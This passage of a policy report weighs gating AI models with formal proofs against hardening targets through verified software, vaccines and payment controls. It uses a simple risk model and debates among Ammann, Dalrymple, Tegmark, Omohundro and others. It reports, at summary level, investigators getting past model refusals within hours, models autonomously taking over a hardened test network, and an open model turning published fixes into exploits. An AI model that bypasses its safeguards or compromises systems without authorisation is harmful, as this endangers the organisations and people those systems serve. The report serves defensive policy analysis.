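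Governments could change this by restricting the release of dangerous open models, but so far they have done little. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework provides for cyber-risk reviews of certain closed models but apparently doesn't cover open ones. Someone who stole a closed model would avoid the delay entirely. In the online discussion of Ammann's reply to her critics, one commenter argued that the leading AI companies were nowhere near secure enough to keep a determined state from stealing their models. If so, a gate needs hardened computers around it just to keep stopping the attackers it would otherwise stop.

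Anthropic banned 832 accounts, which shows that many malicious people still use closed models. But those people may have preferred Claude, and someone who prefers a gated model can still switch after a refusal. We would need to know what banned users did next, but Anthropic can observe only its own service.

The delay is valuable if defenders use it. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which people with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses. If defenders could harden 5% of all targets each month (another invented number), a six-month lag would let them harden 30% before attackers could download an equally capable model. A gate is more useful when hardening is fast, so the two defences complement each other in this respect.

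Some evidence suggests that defenders use early access. Mediafax reproduces a summary of a study of 13 large firms that received Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing in April. These firms disclosed about 120% more flaws than expected from a comparison with 267 Chinese technology firms, which had no access. Compared with 26 large firms from outside China, the gain was only about 40%. Even the smaller figure may not measure what early access achieved, because Anthropic chose the 13 firms and the study counts disclosures rather than prevented attacks.

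Repairs that reach users late reduce this gain. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a study from October 2026 in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The exploits required only one click from the victim. The open model's lag didn't matter for these flaws, because the published fixes revealed where they were.

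### Evidence for the other fractions

Nobody has measured *g* for a proof gate on a general-purpose AI system. GAO's investigators got past trained refusals on four platforms within 12 hours, but a proof gate works differently and might do better or worse. For a narrow system whose operator can define every forbidden output, *g* could be close to one. If a security tester and a criminal both need the same exploit, a gate that checks only the output must either block both requests or allow both. The 0.5 in the example is therefore a guess about a future system, averaged over requests of both kinds.

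If hardening means a proof of correctness, the share *v* must be very small today, because almost no ordinary company relies on software with such a proof. If only one attack in a hundred is aimed at such a system, hardening prevents at most 1% of the harm, while the weakened gate in the example prevents 10%. With *e* at 0.8, hardening prevents more harm than that gate only when *v* exceeds 0.125, or one attack in eight.

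Reaching that level may not require proofs for one system in eight, because many systems share components. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that on 22 October 2026, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many sites use. A verified version of the software that runs PHP would have protected all of those sites from flaws in that software, but not from mistakes in their own pages. Verifying one widely shared component can therefore raise *v* a lot.

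For *e*, the best evidence about proofs is still DARPA's trials, in which a professional team failed to break into the rebuilt vehicles remotely. Ordinary hardening has done worse against AI. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* described a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both models took control of it without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

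Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a range whose protections included a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and software that watches each computer for attacks. The models started with access to the network but no password, and they devised techniques and built tools as they went. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 to crack the range.

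In this test *e* was zero for two of the three models, but several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. No people or AI systems watched for intruders and responded. AISI had switched off one of Windows' important protections for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router let the models reach protected services more directly than intended. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against concluding that AI can now reliably break into any hardened organization, but he told organizations to revisit their risk assessments.

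The network had no machine-checked proofs, so the test doesn't show how a verified system would have fared. DARPA's attackers were people, and they attacked vehicles much simpler than a company network. GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026. If the lag of 6 to 7 months holds, an open model will be as capable around March or April 2027. A similar test on verified software before then would be very useful.

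### Which threats have a target that can be hardened

#### Cyberattacks

The model fits cyberattacks best because engineers can verify parts of the target software and the evidence about open models concerns the relevant skills. That evidence suggests that *u* will be small for most attacks within a year of any new capability. Gating is weak in the long run, and hardening by proof is still weak because *v* is so low. The gate's delay is most useful while defenders repair or replace the software that most attacks go through.

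#### Biological weapons

Hardening against a pathogen means vaccines, protective equipment, clean indoor air and early detection of outbreaks, because the human body has no specification against which to prove anything. Vaccines work against particular pathogens, so *v* is zero for a newly designed one until somebody has developed and distributed a vaccine for it. Like a memory-safety proof, air filters and masks can work against a threat nobody has identified, but people have to have them and use them correctly.

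The Straits Times reports that the British government plans to spend £100 million on a national AI Biosecurity Lab to detect and track biological threats. Detection alone doesn't stop an attack, but it allows the other measures to start sooner. The same announcement includes an extra £120 million for AISI, which tests models before their release, so the government plans to fund both approaches.

Vaccinating some people against a contagious disease also helps protect others, because someone who is immune doesn't pass it on. In the cyber example, by contrast, hardening one target may send the attacker to another. Suppose each infected person would infect three others, and a vaccine reaches a share *v* of people and fully protects a share *e* of those. Each case then causes 3(1 − *ve*) new ones. With the earlier numbers, 0.4 and 0.8, that is about two, so the outbreak keeps growing. It shrinks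 only if *ve* is more than two thirds. Below that threshold hardening slows the outbreak, and above it a small further effort can prevent most of the harm. A toxin or a disease that doesn't spread between people has no such threshold.

We can infer little from the cyber lag about gating biological capabilities, because UK AISI says its results support no conclusions about other capabilities. By December 2025, AISI had found that models outperformed PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments, so AI might help an attacker considerably. But that finding doesn't show how many attackers depend on a gated model, and in any case nobody can produce the proofs that a broad biological gate would require.

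For a gate on laboratory equipment, *u* is the share of attackers who need the gated machine or a supplier that screens orders. Open-weight models don't reduce this share much, because a downloaded model can't supply DNA. The share may rise if AI enables more people without laboratory skills to attempt an attack, because they must order what they need. For biological weapons, it is therefore better to compare synthesis screening with public health, and both can be done without first proving that a sequence is harmless.

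#### Persuasion

Both formal methods work worst against fraud and propaganda. A gate would need a definition of harmful speech, which even Ammann considers intractable, and an older open model can easily write many deceptive messages. Both *u* and *g* are therefore close to zero for a proof gate. A trained refusal or a classifier can prevent more of this misuse.

Fraud targets a person's judgement, which nobody can verify, but some frauds have to pass through software before they succeed. If a caller who imitates a chief executive persuades a clerk to pay an invoice, a payment system that requires a second approval can still stop the transfer, and engineers can prove that the system always requires one. A bank can also delay unusual payments. These measures harden the last step but don't make the clerk any harder to deceive.

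Propaganda has no such step. Digital signatures can show which camera took a picture or which news agency published it, but a genuine picture with a false caption keeps a valid signature. The main alternatives are teaching people to recognize manipulation and correcting false stories quickly. Both are hardening in an everyday sense, but the formal-methods literature contributes nothing to either.

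### ARIA moves its money

ARIA, a public funder, has already shifted resources from gating towards hardening. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. According to Ammann, the programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable "gatekeepers", which this report calls proof gates.

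ARIA had set aside £18 million for a non-profit organization to develop the machine learning for this workflow, and it paid several teams to prepare detailed proposals, but it dropped the plan in November 2025. David Dalrymple, the programme's director at the time and lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). He had told colleagues that he would probably select none of the applicants, because he now expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the required capabilities. ARIA's technology chief asked whether they could stop right away, and the chief executive agreed.

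The £18 million went to mathematical tools for modelling and proof. ARIA then dropped a planned round of applications in physical systems and made cybersecurity the main field for trying out the tools. Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, became its director. In her May 2026 thesis, she explained the change of direction. AI had progressed faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

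Neither reason is that a malicious requester can write the specification, but ARIA does discuss misuse elsewhere in its explanations. According to Ammann's programme page, progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not become openly available. This concerns *u* in the model, because a gate protects less if dangerous models are available without one. Dalrymple also said that general AI makes more people capable of sophisticated cyberattacks, and that hardening critical systems is part of protecting the public. His leading candidate was a verified firewall for connections between parts of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. These connections once ran over dedicated wires and now use the internet.

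ARIA's decision to cancel the machine-learning work is only weak evidence that hardening prevents more misuse than gating. ARIA expected others to do that work, which is a good reason for a small funder to spend its money elsewhere even if gates work well. The tools it is paying for could also serve a gate later. Kathleen Fisher, who led the HACMS programme, has since become ARIA's chief executive. She knows the evidence from HACMS better than almost anyone, but she may also be inclined to build on it.

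The new funding hasn't produced results yet. ARIA first asked for teams to build verified security-critical components and a separate team to attack them, with applications due by July 2026. It reopened the call for builders in September. The builders in Ammann's programme will work in eight-week cycles and send each verified system to the attacking team, which could provide the missing measurement of *e*. In mid-November ARIA still hadn't announced the first-round winners. Second-round applicants were due to hear by 30 November, and ARIA reserves the right to fund nobody in a given round.

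### Where the positions part

Tegmark and Omohundro want gates on AI systems, on the chips that run them and on dangerous machines. They reason that a sufficiently capable AI will find any weakness that a proof hasn't ruled out. Ammann would secure critical infrastructure first and use gates in well-understood domains. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but says it can't replace work on the safety of AI systems themselves. Dickson expects no strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats in the near future from gates or any other method that requires a model of the physical world.

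None of these five people objects to proving software correct, but their priorities differ because they disagree about several facts.

#### Can anyone keep ungated models rare?

Gating everything works only if attackers can't easily obtain a powerful model and an ungated computer to run it on. Omohundro himself has pointed out how uncertain this is. He wrote that the problem is simpler if powerful AI requires trillion-dollar data centres, which governments can regulate, but that recent results suggested even models small enough for a phone might be able to cause harm. He proposed a form of hardening, building infrastructure that powerful AI can't subvert, which puts his position close to Ammann's.

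The lag of open models supports the pessimistic view for existing software. It doesn't rule out Tegmark and Omohundro's plan for chips that run only approved programs, because those chips would apply the same check to open models. But governments would have to agree on the requirement and wait for the old chips to wear out, and ARIA no longer counts on them agreeing in time.

#### How much serious harm passes through software?

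Ammann expects that securing critical infrastructure would reduce the risk of large-scale havoc from both malicious people and AI systems. She argues that this would be a big achievement even if proofs only ever covered software.

Dickson's best counterexample is the Mars rover Perseverance. Its engineers used a formal tool to guarantee that the landing software wouldn't fail because of its own bugs. About half of all Mars missions have failed, but one analysis attributes only about 20% of the failure risk to software. In the model's terms, *v* is 0.2, so hardening can prevent at most a fifth of the failures, even if *e* is one.

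Mars missions don't face attackers, and attacks aren't distributed the way accidents are. Where software is the easiest way in, *v* may be much higher than 0.2, at least until defenders verify the software and attackers look for another way in. Nobody seems to have estimated what share of the worst AI-assisted harm would have to go through verifiable software. Such an estimate would do more to settle the argument between Ammann and Dickson than further discussion of proofs.

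#### Will AI make models and proofs cheap in time?

Dickson doubts that AI will transform formal modelling before the dangers arrive. Ammann's programme relies on it doing so in time, although her thesis lists the speed of that progress as an open question. The evidence so far comes mostly from small programs. Faster AI progress doesn't clearly favour either side, because it makes proofs easier to produce and attackers more capable.

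#### Will people settle for systems that a gate can cover?

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that ordinary software won't outperform machine learning at the things machine learning does best. People will therefore keep using systems that no proof covers, and someone has to deal with their risks. He also thinks that a tool which only answers questions is an unstable arrangement, because its user can trivially turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would be best and having a robot carry it out.

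A malicious requester can add the loop as easily as anyone else. Omohundro replies that the gate should stand between the AI system and its actions, so that each action in the loop needs its own proof. This works for a robot with a compliant controller, but a requester who uses their own robot can leave the controller out.

One critic in the discussion of Ammann's reply wrote that fixing the sorry state of software security would be great but wasn't really an AI safety agenda. That is a serious objection if the danger is an AI system with bad goals, since secure banks and power grids don't make the AI itself any safer. The objection is weaker when the aim is to prevent deliberate misuse, because a hardened server withstands an attack whoever is behind it.
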